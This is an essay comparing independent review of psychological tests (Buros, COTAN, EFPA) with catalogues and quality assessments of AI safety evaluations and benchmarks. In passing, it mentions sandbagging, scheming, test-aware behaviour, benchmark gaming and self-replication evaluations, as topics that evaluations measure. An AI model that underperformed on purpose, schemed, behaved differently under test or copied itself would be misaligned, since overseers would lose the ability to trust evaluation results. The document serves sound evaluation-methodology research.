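# Critical test review from psychometrics and its use for catalogues of AI safety evaluations

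## What a test review is and what catalogues of AI safety evaluations record

A test review is a published judgement of how well a test serves its stated uses, written by experts independent of the test's makers. Psychologists and teachers have had such reviews since 1938, when Oscar Buros published the first *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, and they consult them before choosing a test of, for example, intelligence, anxiety or reading. AI developers and governments now depend on safety evaluations, which test an AI model for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour. Several catalogues list these evaluations, but an entry usually describes an evaluation without judging its quality.

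### Listing a test and judging it

The Buros Center for Testing, the non-profit organisation that continues Buros's work, lists tests in one publication and reviews them in another. *Tests in Print* is a bibliography of all known commercially available tests in English. According to the Center's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an entry gives the test's purpose, publisher, price, acronym, intended population, administration time, publication dates and authors, and whether the test is still in print. The *Mental Measurements Yearbook* also describes each test, but it adds reviews, usually two per test, written by independent reviewers. The reviewers discuss the test's development, evaluate its technical characteristics and add their own commentary.

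Suppose a school wants a reading test to sort its eleven-year-olds into two groups. The head teacher can learn from the bibliography that a test for that age exists, how long it takes and what it costs. The reviews cover whether a child who is placed in the lower group would be placed there again next week, and whether that child has any trouble reading at all.

### The measurement terms

The same reading test, with invented numbers, illustrates the terms that reviewers use. A *test* is a standard procedure for sampling someone's behaviour and turning the sample into a number or a category. This one has 40 questions on short passages. The *score* is the resulting number, which for Ana is 27. The *construct* is the ability or tendency that the test is meant to measure, here reading comprehension. A score can also depend on things other than the construct. If children can answer the questions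 about volcanoes without reading the passage, their scores partly reflect general knowledge.

*Reliability* is how far scores stay the same when someone repeats the testing procedure. The classical model treats an observed score X as a true score T (the average over many hypothetical repetitions) plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between pupils:

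r = Var(T) / Var(X)

The standard error of measurement expresses the reliability, r, in points on the test. It equals the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − r), so a test with a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.84 has a standard error of 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 points.

Ana's 27 means little until someone compares it with other scores. *Norms* are the score distribution of a described reference group. If a national sample of eleven-year-olds averaged 30, with the same standard deviation of 6 and a roughly normal distribution, Ana did better than about 31% of them. A *cut score* is the score at which a decision or classification changes. Suppose the school gives extra help to everyone who scores below 25. Ana is above that by two points, which is less than one standard error, so there is a real chance she would score below 25 if she took the test again.

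*Validity evidence* is evidence that a score supports a particular interpretation and use. For placement, the school would want to know whether teachers who have not seen the scores think that pupils scoring below 25 struggle with classroom texts. This is called *criterion evidence* because it relates the score to an outcome outside the test. Each use needs its own validity evidence, since the same scores might be fine for placing pupils but useless for ranking their teachers.

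A test's *manual* tells users how to give, score and interpret the test, and what evidence supports it. For a test without a Yearbook review, the Buros Center for Testing advises users to weigh content coverage, intended use, administration guidelines, evidence of validity and reliability, reporting recommendations and investigations of bias. A bibliography entry contains almost none of this information.

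### Two kinds of safety evaluation

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests what harmful things a model can do, or help people do, when it tries its best. One example is testing for self-replication. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) summarises this work as testing whether an AI agent can obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), secure computing resources and create copies of itself.

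An *alignment evaluation* measures how a model tends to behave when it could do otherwise. In June 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when a user asks. It covers five languages, in text and speech, and draws on the ways real users probe. RealityTest is an alignment evaluation because current chatbots are plainly able to say that they are AIs, and it tests whether they do.

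The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* reports the criticism that much research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, fails to distinguish a model's capacity to cause harm from its propensity to do so. Catalogues do not always separate capability from propensity either. Arb Research has a category named "Capability evals" for tools that check for "a certain capability or propensity".

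People who did not build an evaluation often rely on its results. Developers use them to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, governments use them to assess risk, and outside researchers base scientific claims on them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that these users bear the burden when evaluators report results badly. This group of users will likely grow, since NAAIMES (2026), an international network that has written guidance for third-party evaluators, expects businesses and governments to need high-quality measurement science to decide how to adopt AI.

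### What the catalogues contain

Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations for Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. The collection started in May 2024 as a set of examples and grew to more than 120 evaluations. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that users wanted evaluations they could trust, but thorough checks on every submission created too much friction, and the maintainers could not keep up quality and compatibility in a single package. Since 8 May 2026, the collection has therefore accepted new evaluations only as entries in a register. Contributors keep the code in their own repository and submit a short file that points to one fixed version of it.

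A new entry goes through two sets of checks, which the register's user guide from Inspect Evals spells out. The automated checks confirm that:

- the submission adds no more than ten entries;
- the file contains the required fields in the right format;
- the repository is public on GitHub;
- the fixed version exists there;
- the entry and its tasks do not share a name with existing ones.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, then reads the code and confirms that:

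- a function exists for every task that the entry declares;
- each task file uses Inspect and sets up a task with a dataset and a scorer;
- the title and description match what the code does;
- the code does not mine cryptocurrency, steal credentials, execute arbitrary shell commands or run model-written code without isolation.

Claude also flags entries with suspiciously similar names, but this does not block them. Maintainers can waive Claude's objections, though not the automated ones.

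The description check comes closest to judging quality, since an evaluation should fail if its code does less than its title describes. But the check only compares the description with the code. An evaluation described as a test of knowledge about deception, and made up of fifty multiple-choice questions about lying, would presumably pass. A user who took its score as a sign of how honestly a model behaves would get no warning.

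Inspect Evals used to require more. Its *Evaluation Checklist* required contributors to supply a validity report on the evaluation's name, dataset and scoring, and an analysis of the transcripts for each model in the accompanying results. A human maintainer then reviewed the code. This was still not test review in the psychologists' sense, because the contributor produced the validity report, preferably with the help of an AI agent. The *Technical Contribution Guide* now offers the agent-checkable checklist for self-review and no longer enforces it. The guidelines on validity and scoring are also "not mandatory" for the register, although the maintainers plan to show how far each entry follows them.

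UK AISI's *Evals*, a broader listing for Inspect users, is sparser still, and some entries in its coding section contain little useful information. SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, appears twice, with 731 samples and the same paper each time. According to one description, the set-up guards against cheating by isolating the code's edit history and blocking access to GitHub. The other description mentions no such protection. That version may lack it, or the description may omit it, and in either case a reader cannot tell how much the protection changes the scores. The entry for MLE-bench gives a sample count of 1 but describes 75 Kaggle competitions. Some entries are more informative. The one for RExBench, which tests whether agents can extend existing research, includes a comparison over three runs, in which the agent scored 100% on one of the two tasks in the new implementation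 and 66.67% in the original. This is some evidence, though not much, about how far scores depend on the implementation, and most of the entries around it have nothing similar.

SafetyPrompts is a catalogue of open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Its broad definition of safety covers topics from social bias and toxic language to power-seeking. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 datasets and recorded 23 pieces of information about each, including its stated purpose. They deliberately left out judgements of quality, mainly because datasets serve different purposes and their usefulness depends on context. This is a good reason not to publish a single league table, but a weaker reason not to review their quality, since a reviewer can say that a test suits one use and not another.

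Röttger and colleagues write in their discussion that RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, which ask a model to complete a snippet of text, do not reflect how people use current chat models. A catalogue user would see only that the format is "autocomplete". Yet both were among the five open safety datasets that developers used most in the 29 model releases they examined. All five dated from 2020 or 2022, while more than two thirds of the catalogued datasets came out in 2023 or later. Röttger and colleagues did not test why developers chose the older ones, but habit is a plausible explanation where nobody publishes judgements of the datasets.

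The *Shallow review* has evaluation pages covering twelve research areas, such as autonomy, deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and each entry describes a whole area. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says that its reviewers are not specialists in most of the topics. The entries include judgements in a field for critiques. The deception entry, for instance, reports the objection that the test scenarios are "artificial and contrived", but a reader cannot tell which of the thirteen listed outputs this objection affects most. The entry on weapons of mass destruction lists six outputs and one critique, which is itself one of the six.

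*Evaluation Cards* goes furthest towards assessment. Reuel and colleagues combine records on 635 benchmarks and about 100,000 results, and compute four signals: whether a report contains the settings needed to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different set-ups are comparable. These signals assess the reporting. The paper describes the completeness score as measuring "adequacy not rigor", and the cards give no grades or pass marks. The median benchmark fills only 10.7% of the documentation fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching metadata record to draw on, so some fields may be blank because the catalogue has not yet collected information that the makers did write down.

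| Catalogue | An entry covers | Descriptive fields | Fields that judge quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register, by Inspect Evals | One evaluation | Title, description, code location and version, tasks, tags, maintainers, reported results | None |
| Listing for Inspect users, by UK AISI | One implementation of an evaluation | Name, category, tags, sample count, task identifier, paper, short description | None |
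| SafetyPrompts, by Röttger and colleagues | One dataset | 23 fields on purpose, format, size, language, creation, access, licence and publication, with notes | None |
| *Shallow review*, by Arb Research | One research area | Description, theory of change, approach, target case, names, funders, staff estimate, outputs | Critiques, for the area as a whole |
| *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues | One benchmark and its reported results | Benchmark metadata, run settings, model data, who reported the score | Four signals, about the reporting only |

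### Choosing between two entries

*A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025) describes two collections of unsafe requests that a developer might use to test whether a new model refuses them. HarmEval has 550 machine-written prompts in 11 categories and no specified licence. JBBBehaviours has 100 prompts in 10 categories, some hand-written and some from two older datasets, under the permissive MIT licence. It also comes with 100 harmless prompts, which would help to detect a model that refuses everything.

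From these entries the developer can work out which set is cheaper to run and which has clear terms of use. The entries do not answer the questions that matter most for a decision about release:

- Does a model that refuses these requests also refuse the ones that real users will make?
- Who or what decides whether a reply counts as a refusal, and how often is that decision wrong?
- How much would the refusal rate move if someone ran the test again, or reworded the prompts?
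- How did other models score, and under what settings?
- How low a refusal rate should hold up a release, and what is the basis for that number?
- Has the model already seen the prompts in training? (JBBBehaviours reuses public material, so this is a live worry.)
- Can the model tell that these prompts come from a test, and does it behave differently when it can?
- Has anyone other than the dataset's makers looked into any of this?

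## How psychology built independent test review and what it changed

Users of psychological tests once faced similar unanswered questions. In the 1930s Oscar Buros, a professor at Rutgers University, doubted the reliability of about nine in ten standardised tests. To check, he had 133 experts judge the tests, and published their findings as *The 1938 Mental Measurements Yearbook*.

### Buros and the Yearbook

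Test publishers saw advance copies and appealed to Buros "in the name of common decency" to stop the presses. Most tests came from commercial publishers and earned good profits for them and for the tests' authors. *About Oscar Buros*, from the Buros Center for Testing, reprints this account from a Wisconsin newspaper of December 1939, which retold an article in *Time*. By then some publishers had broken off relations with Buros, and he had recruited 245 experts for a second yearbook, including Charles Spearman, the London psychologist known for the theory of general intelligence.

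The experts approved of some tests and found absurdities in others. One personality test asked high-school students whether they thought their school was run like a prison. The reviewer doubted that students would have the courage, or the wish, to answer honestly. Someone with no stake in selling the test can see this problem by reading the questions, without any data.

Buros edited the series for 40 years, starting in the basement of a rented house with very little money. He also wanted to build an organisation to offer evaluation services and lead research on testing, but according to the Buros Center for Testing he never found the funds. After he died in 1978, his widow, Luella Buros, kept the project going, and it moved to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln.

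To get a pair of reviews in the Yearbook today, a test must be commercially available, in English, and new, revised or widely used since it last appeared in the series. Since the fourteenth volume (2001), it must also come with enough documentation of its technical quality, as the Buros Center for Testing explains in *Mental Measurements Yearbook*. This spares reviewers from writing about tests they cannot judge, but a badly documented test now gets no review instead of a negative one. New volumes are supposed to appear every three years (the last gap was four), and individual reviews go online as soon as the editors finish them. The center's online service covers more than 3,500 commercial tests, most of them with reviews.

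### The professional Standards

The first professional standards for tests came sixteen years after the first yearbook. In 1954 the American Psychological Association (APA) published technical recommendations for psychological tests, and a year later a committee from two educational organisations produced a counterpart for achievement tests. In 1966 a joint committee replaced both documents with a single set of standards. It represented the APA, NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education) and AERA (the American Educational Research Association). New editions of what are now the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* followed in 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014, according to the three organisations' *history of the standards*. The 2014 edition emphasised testing in education policy and at work, access for all test takers, and technology.

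The *Standards* are being revised again. AERA announced the committee in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In June 2026, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) gave early autumn as the target for public comment.

The Standards describe good practice in general, so someone still has to apply them to a particular test. Dutch psychologists built a rating system for this.

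### How the Dutch committee reviews a test

No specific Dutch law governs the quality of psychological tests or who may use them, so the Dutch Psychological Association tried to improve testing by informing people. In 1959 it founded a Committee on Testing (COTAN). The committee's first catalogue, in 1961, described 247 tests without rating them, much like the catalogues that now exist for AI safety evaluations. COTAN added ratings in 1969, according to *The Dutch Review Process for Evaluating the Quality of Psychological Tests* (2010), an inside account by Evers, Sijtsma and two other COTAN members.

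COTAN first gave each test a single grade from A to F. It grew dissatisfied with this system because one test could earn a grade through adequate reliability and another could earn the same grade through adequate validity evidence, so a user who cared about only one of these could not tell the tests apart by their grades. In 1980 COTAN switched to separate ratings on five criteria, which drew on the 1974 Standards, and re-rated every test it had already graded. It split two of the criteria in 1997, making seven. A 2009 revision kept the seven and extended them to computer-based tests and newer statistical methods.

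A COTAN review has six steps:

1. Two anonymous raters assess the test independently. They are experts in that type of test, and they never rate their own tests or those of colleagues in the same organisation.
2. Each rater answers a set of questions on every criterion, with the help of detailed guidelines. Some are *key questions*, and a negative answer to one of these makes the rating on that criterion "insufficient", however good the other answers are.
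3. If the test passes the key questions, the rater combines the answers by fixed rules into "insufficient", "sufficient" or "good".
4. Where the two raters' final ratings differ on any criterion, they discuss them and have to reach agreement. COTAN's senior editor monitors this, brings in a third rater if necessary, merges the comments and makes the final decision.
5. The test's author receives the ratings and comments and can respond. Fewer than 5% of cases end in a changed rating.
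6. COTAN publishes the result.

The key questions set a low bar for some criteria and a high one for others:

| Criterion | Key questions |
|---|---|
| Theoretical basis | Is it clear what the test measures, for whom, and for what use? |
| Test materials | Are the questions standardised and the scoring objective, or at least clear and complete? Is the content inoffensive to particular groups? |
| Manual | Is there one? |
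| Norms | Are there norms? Are they current? Are the reference groups large and representative enough? |
| Reliability | Is there any information about it? |
| Construct validity (does the test measure the intended construct?) | Is there any information about it? |
| Criterion validity (do scores go with outcomes outside the test?) | Is there any information about it? |

For a test's theoretical basis, for example, the rules in force since April 2021 (COTAN, 2022) have raters give 1 to 3 points for each part of the key question: the construct, the intended group and the use. Raters also score two further questions, on where the idea for the test came from and why its content is relevant. A total of 8 or 9 on the key question earns a "good" if both further questions get at least 2 points, a "sufficient" if one of them gets 1, and an "insufficient" if both do. Suppose the manual of the reading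 test from the previous section described the construct and the age group perfectly but left out what the scores were for. The test would get 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points on the key question. Another test could reach "sufficient" with 7 points, but this one could not, because it got only 1 point for the use.

The right of reply is narrow. According to COTAN (2020), a publisher has four weeks to respond to a review. It can argue that the raters should have weighed the submitted evidence differently, object to the wording of the explanation, or supply missing data that COTAN has asked for. It cannot send new analyses, further studies or rewritten chapters of the manual. The publisher gets one reply per review, and anything new has to wait for a re-review, which it can request only after a year because COTAN has limited capacity.

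These limits keep a review from turning into a long negotiation, but they also cause resentment. In January 2021 COTAN rated the reliability and validity of COTAPP, a neuropsychological test, as insufficient. Its developers responded a week later in *Zorgen over de COTAN-beoordelingsprocedure voor het neuropsychologisch testgebruik* (2021). They objected that COTAN had left out evidence and allowed no dialogue, and they questioned whether its general criteria suit neuropsychological tests. The developers had an obvious interest in a better rating, but any reviewer who uses a single form for very different tests has to expect the last objection.

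COTAN publishes the seven ratings with the raters' explanations but without an overall verdict, so users have to decide which ratings matter for their purpose. For reviews completed after July 2015, it also publishes a structured description of research on the test's fairness, as Boom, the database's publisher, describes in *De COTAN Documentatie is vernieuwd*.

### The European review model

The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) wrote a review form that national associations can adopt and adapt. EFPA built the first version from British, Spanish and Dutch forms after a workshop in 2000. Version 5.0, the *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (August 2025), replaced a version from 2013.

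The form has three parts. Part A gives the test's name and publisher, what it measures and in whom, how scoring works, and what the buyer gets. It ends with a neutral, self-contained summary, usually of 200 to 300 words. Reviewers mostly take this information from the publisher and save their criticism for later, so Part A is close to a catalogue entry.

In Part B, the evaluation, reviewers rate the test's rationale and documentation, its materials, norms, reliability, validity, support for fair use, and any computer-generated reports. They then give a reasoned judgement about when people should and should not use the test and what expertise users need. Part C is the bibliography.

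The ratings run from 0 to 4:

- 0: no information, or too little to give a rating
- 1: inadequate
- 2: adequate
- 3: good
- 4: excellent

Reviewers also decide which qualities are critical to using the test safely for its stated purpose. Validity, reliability and norms are critical by default. A test rated 0 or 1 on any critical quality falls below the minimum standard, and reviewers should recommend it only for research or for exceptional use by highly skilled experts.

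Suppose the reading test got a 4 for its documentation, a 4 for its materials, a 3 for norms, a 3 for reliability and a 0 for validity, because nobody had checked whether low scorers actually struggle to read. The average is 2.8, close to good, but the test still fails under EFPA's rule. The rule also penalizes missing evidence as severely as bad evidence, so the publisher has to supply the evidence and would gain nothing by leaving out a study because it suspected its test was poor.

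EFPA provides benchmarks for many ratings but calls them guides, and it tells reviewers to use their judgement to reach overall ratings. Countries can merge points on the rating scale, such as 3 and 4, as long as they still distinguish inadequate from adequate. EFPA does not endorse the tests that reviewers rate with its form, and publishers may not imply in advertising that it does.

*The internationalization of test reviewing* (2012) compared the Buros, Dutch, European, German and Brazilian systems. The five systems differed on most points of procedure, content and format, but generally agreed on which qualities of a test need review. This agreement is mild support for the list of qualities, though weaker than if the systems had developed separately, because the European form borrowed heavily from the Dutch one.

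### What the reviewers found

COTAN's numerical ratings make it possible to follow the quality of a country's tests over time. Evers and colleagues gave each "insufficient" 1 point, each "sufficient" 2 and each "good" 3, averaged the ratings for each test and then averaged across tests. They left out research instruments and Flemish tests, which usually lack Dutch norms. The percentages below are the shares of tests with an "insufficient":

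| | 1982 | 1992 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical basis | 22% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Test materials | 18% | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Manual | – | – | 28% | 23% |
| Norms | 69% | 65% | 59% | 56% |
| Reliability | 46% | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| Construct validity | 57% | 50% | 35% | 34% |
| Criterion validity | – | – | 67% | 59% |
| Mean quality (1 to 3) | 1.84 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| Number of tests | 236 | 299 | 372 | 540 |

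(In 1982 and 1992 the row for materials included the manual, and the row for construct validity covered all validity evidence.)

Average quality rose at every date, but by 2009 most tests still had insufficient norms and criterion validity. The apparent progress on criterion validity after 2000 arose because in 2009 COTAN treated this criterion as not applicable to 12% of tests, mainly educational ones that do not aim to predict anything. Among the remaining tests, about 68% were rated insufficient, practically the same share as in 2000.

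These two criteria probably lag because they are expensive to meet. A developer can improve a manual without collecting data, but norms require a large, representative sample, and COTAN often found samples that were too small, unrepresentative or poorly described. Criterion evidence requires following test takers in classrooms, clinics or jobs, and tests were usually rated "insufficient" on it because nobody had done any research. Reviewers can point out that research is missing but cannot pay for it. Evers and colleagues suggest that developers and publishers could collect such data together, and report that a Dutch initiative in special education did this successfully.

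Readers also learn little from the ratings about how test takers arrive at their answers, which was the Buros reviewer's worry about the prison question. COTAN's guidelines list five kinds of research on construct validity, such as whether related tests give similar results. Research on how people answer would fit only under a sixth, catch-all heading.

### Whether reviewing improved the tests

The rise from 1.84 to 2.03 is weak evidence that COTAN made Dutch tests better. The rise is also small, about a tenth of the range between the worst and best possible averages, and nearly all of it came before 2000.

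Nobody rated tests over the same years in a similar country that had no reviews, so we cannot know how much Dutch tests would have improved anyway. Some improvement seems likely, because between 1982 and 2009 developers gained faster computers, easier statistical software, online data collection and better methods of test construction. Evers and colleagues list these influences and write only that COTAN "may have contributed".

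The set of tests also changed. Arne Evers's earlier analysis of the ratings up to 2000 found that the average rose much more through adding new tests and removing old ones than through revising existing tests. Reviewing may still have had an effect, since bad ratings may have driven weak tests out of use or taught developers what a new test needs. But weak tests may equally have disappeared because they were old. COTAN removed only a few tests between 2000 and 2009, which may be one reason the average barely moved in those years.

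Changes in the criteria make the comparison harder still. The share of tests with insufficient construct validity fell from 50% in 1992 to 35% in 2000, the largest improvement in the table. Between those dates, COTAN moved criterion validity, for which 67% of tests were insufficient, into a separate rating. Removing this weakest evidence from the row may explain part of the improvement. When COTAN finished its 2009 revision, it had two raters apply the old system and two others apply the new one to the same five tests. The results differed systematically on two criteria, theoretical basis and norms, and Evers and colleagues conclude that old and new ratings of norms are not comparable.

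How people use the ratings is more direct evidence of influence. COTAN receives several requests a week about the quality of specific tests. Some government institutions require the agencies they sponsor to use only tests that COTAN rates at least sufficient, companies often ask for "COTAN-proof" tests in commercial tenders, and most Dutch psychology departments teach the system. This gives developers good reason to care about their ratings, although the account comes from COTAN's own members, who do not quantify most of it. A better study would follow individual tests through a revision and check whether developers were more likely to fix weaknesses that raters had criticised than weaknesses that raters had missed.

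The series of averages ends in 2009. Boom's *COTAN Documentatie* reports more than 800 rated tests, but that count doesn't measure their average quality. Any later averages would also have to be compared cautiously with the earlier ones, because COTAN has changed its rules for turning answers into ratings at least twice since 2009. The reprint of Evers, Lucassen and colleagues' *COTAN review system for evaluating test quality* (2009) includes revised tables from July 2015, and COTAN changed them again in April 2021.

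Few other countries have comparable experience reviewing tests. British reviewers published evaluations of 70 tests between 1990 and 2009. By 2009, German reviewers had evaluated 13 and Norwegian reviewers 8. A 2002 survey found more than 800 tests in use in the Netherlands alone.

### Barrett's objection to the European model

All of this assumes that the reviewers ask for the right evidence. Barrett (2017), in *The EFPA Test-Review Model*, argues that for reliability and validity they do not. He accepts much of the 2013 version of the model, including the description of the test, the ratings of computer-generated reports and the final evaluation. His objection concerns the statistics, and it goes roughly like this:

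1. The model tells reviewers to look for statistics such as correlations, factor analysis (which groups questions that people tend to answer alike) and item response models (which estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale).
2. These methods treat the attribute as a quantity, or at least as something with equal intervals. The step from an IQ of 69 to 71 would have to be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 110 to 112.
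3. Nobody has shown that any psychological attribute has this structure, and psychologists rarely try to test it. Here Barrett relies on Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement.
4. The statistics therefore give test scores a precision that no evidence supports.

Barrett supports this with a simulation. He measured 40 objects of known length with a ruler whose 16 divisions were unequal, then fitted a Rasch model, a simple kind of item response model, to the results. If such models could recover a true scale from crude observations, the fitted model should have revealed the unequal spacing. Instead, it placed the divisions at roughly equal distances. Ben Wright, a leading advocate of Rasch models, replied that the data contained too little random error for the model to work. Barrett found this bizarre, since more careful observation ought to make measurement easier. The simulation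 illustrates that a scale's equal units may come from the model rather than from what was measured, though one small simulation cannot show that item response models always fail.

Barrett also warns that psychologists could face trouble in court. In one US Supreme Court case, a death sentence depended partly on an average IQ of 70.66, and he doubts that anyone could justify the two decimal places under cross-examination. He works for Cognadev, a test company, and presents one of its products as perhaps the first serious commercial example of a newer kind of test that the model does not suit. He therefore stands to gain from different criteria, though that does not make his argument wrong.

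The psychologist Frank Schmidt replied, in an online comment that Barrett quotes, that there is plenty of evidence that many psychological scales have equal or nearly equal intervals. The comment gives none of this evidence. Barrett asked for it and says he received no answer.

A better reply is to grant that the intervals may be unequal and ask which conclusions depend on their being equal. Suppose two pupils at school A score 20 and 30 on the reading test, and two pupils at school B both score 26. School B has the higher average, 26 against 25. Now suppose the top of the scale is compressed, so that a score of 30 should really be 40. The order of the pupils stays the same, but school A now has the higher average, 30 against 26. The comparison of averages therefore depends on the assumption of equal intervals. The decision to give extra help to everyone below 25 does not change, because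 it depends only on the order.

Many uses of tests resemble the second case. Percentile norms require only that scores put people in order, and so does criterion evidence if the claim is that pupils below the cut score struggle more often than pupils above it. Barrett's own proposals fit this reply well. He would have reviewers assume only that scores put people in order or into classes, check whether people get the same result when they retake the test, and demand outside evidence for every claim about what a result means. Reviewers using COTAN's or EFPA's form already look for consistent results on retesting and for outside evidence.

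Barrett's advice to compare the scores themselves when a test is repeated is useful even to people who reject the rest of his argument. Psychologists often report the correlation between the two rounds instead. If every pupil scored five points higher the second time, the correlation would be perfect, even though no pupil had got the same score twice and some would have crossed the cut score.

EFPA kept the disputed methods in version 5.0, which has separate ratings for internal consistency (how strongly scores on a test's questions correlate with each other) and for item response models. It also explicitly extended the review model to tests that use machine learning, one of the newer kinds of test Barrett thought it could not handle. His objection therefore still applies to the current form, but more strongly to some uses of a test than to others. A reviewer could accept the reading test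 for deciding who gets extra help but reject it for ranking schools by their average scores.

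## Existing attempts to judge the quality of AI evaluations

Most attempts by AI researchers to judge the quality of their field's tests date from 2024 or later. They have concentrated on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, many of them unrelated to safety. Some groups surveyed the literature, some scored benchmarks against a list of criteria, and one tried to pass the tests without the skill the tests were meant to measure.

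### Surveys of the field

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly criticise benchmarking. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though the views are their own. They note that several provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks. They started from well-cited critiques and followed the references and citations, so they may have missed criticism that other critics don't cite.

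Eriksson and colleagues sorted the problems with benchmarks into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak validity and gaming. In one example, an image model appeared to detect collapsed lungs accurately, but it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. On images without drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The paper does not rate individual benchmarks, so readers cannot use it to find out which of these problems a particular benchmark has.

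Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, counted how common some of these problems are. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a keyword search left 2,189. A language model then cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. One expert coded each paper on what the benchmark should measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it. The main findings were:

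- 78% of papers defined what they measured, but almost half of the definitions were contested ("harmlessness" is an example).
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should.

The last figure is generous, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

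A second expert also coded 46 of the papers, with an average agreement of 0.52 on a kappa scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coding of any single paper is therefore unreliable, but the errors would have to be large and one-sided to turn 16% into a majority. A bigger limitation for safety is that only 8.1% of the papers, about 36, measured alignment, and the sample excludes tests that AI companies release without peer review.

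Bean and colleagues also briefly assessed GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. They found it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but thought that scores had probably risen partly because models had seen the questions in training. They asked for more clarity when people interpret the scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Their assessment is very close to a test review because it separates a use that the scores support from one that needs more evidence.

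Later surveys focused more on safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks using ideas from engineering and risk theory. It recommends, among other things, that developers map what their tests cannot measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent validity (scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same concept) and discriminant validity (scores should correlate less with scores on tests of different concepts). It reports limitations in safety benchmarks and raises the concern that people could use this finding to argue against safety testing altogether. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) examines how individual design choices in widely used safety benchmarks affect the claims that people base on them.

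### Scoring benchmarks one by one

A user choosing a benchmark needs judgements of particular benchmarks. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) scored 24 in *BetterBench*. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and settled on 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for acknowledging it without addressing it, and otherwise 0. At least two authors scored each benchmark independently and then had to agree on the scores. The scores are listed on a public website, where people who dispute them can submit corrections.

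Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results, and 14 neither repeated their evaluations nor reported statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers regularly reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

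*BetterBench* gives all criteria equal weight, so commenting the code counts as much as defining the ability that the benchmark tests. Reuel and colleagues concede that developers could focus on the criteria that are easiest to meet. Under the European review form for psychological tests, by contrast, a test that fails on validity falls below the minimum standard however good its manual is. *BetterBench* does not assess whether a benchmark suits a concrete use. It also leaves out whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure, because that would need in-depth analysis by experts in each field. A high score therefore mostly means that a benchmark is well documented and easy to run.

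McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, focused on people who base decisions on a benchmark. Their system, BenchRisk, adapts a risk-management procedure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They listed 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures that reduce these risks. Each failure has a severity S between 0 and 1, and its likelihood starts at 1. Each measure i cuts the severity by a fraction aᵢ, the likelihood by a fraction bᵢ, or both. The benchmark's credit for dealing with that failure is the risk it removes:

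credit = S − S × ∏(1 − aᵢ) × ∏(1 − bᵢ)

For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, restricts such runs, which BenchRisk treats as cutting the likelihood of the failure by 0.7. AILuminate therefore gets 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, has no such restriction and gets no points. These inputs are expert estimates, not observed failure rates, so small differences between final scores mean little.

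McGregor and colleagues added up the credits on five dimensions (comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity) and scaled them from 0 to 100. The median benchmark averaged 40. RealToxicityPrompts, popular with developers despite its age, averaged 25, the second-lowest of the 26 benchmarks. Only two benchmarks scored above 28 for longevity, mainly because academics publish their test questions so that others can replicate the results.

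AILuminate scored highest, with 74, but it shares an author with BenchRisk, as do two other benchmarks on the list. It was also one of the first two benchmarks the team analysed, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably favours those analysed early. They plan to let developers score their own benchmarks without supplying evidence, on the grounds that developers know details that outsiders do not. By contrast, COTAN, the Dutch test committee, never lets experts rate their own tests and counts missing evidence against a test.

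Five BenchRisk authors separately scored one benchmark, BBQ, which tests for social bias. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, four agreed on 33, and they split three to two on 46. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree on about 79% of the measures. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement on these yes-or-no questions, is 0.53. Agreement could be lower on less familiar benchmarks, because the team had used BBQ to clarify its definitions.

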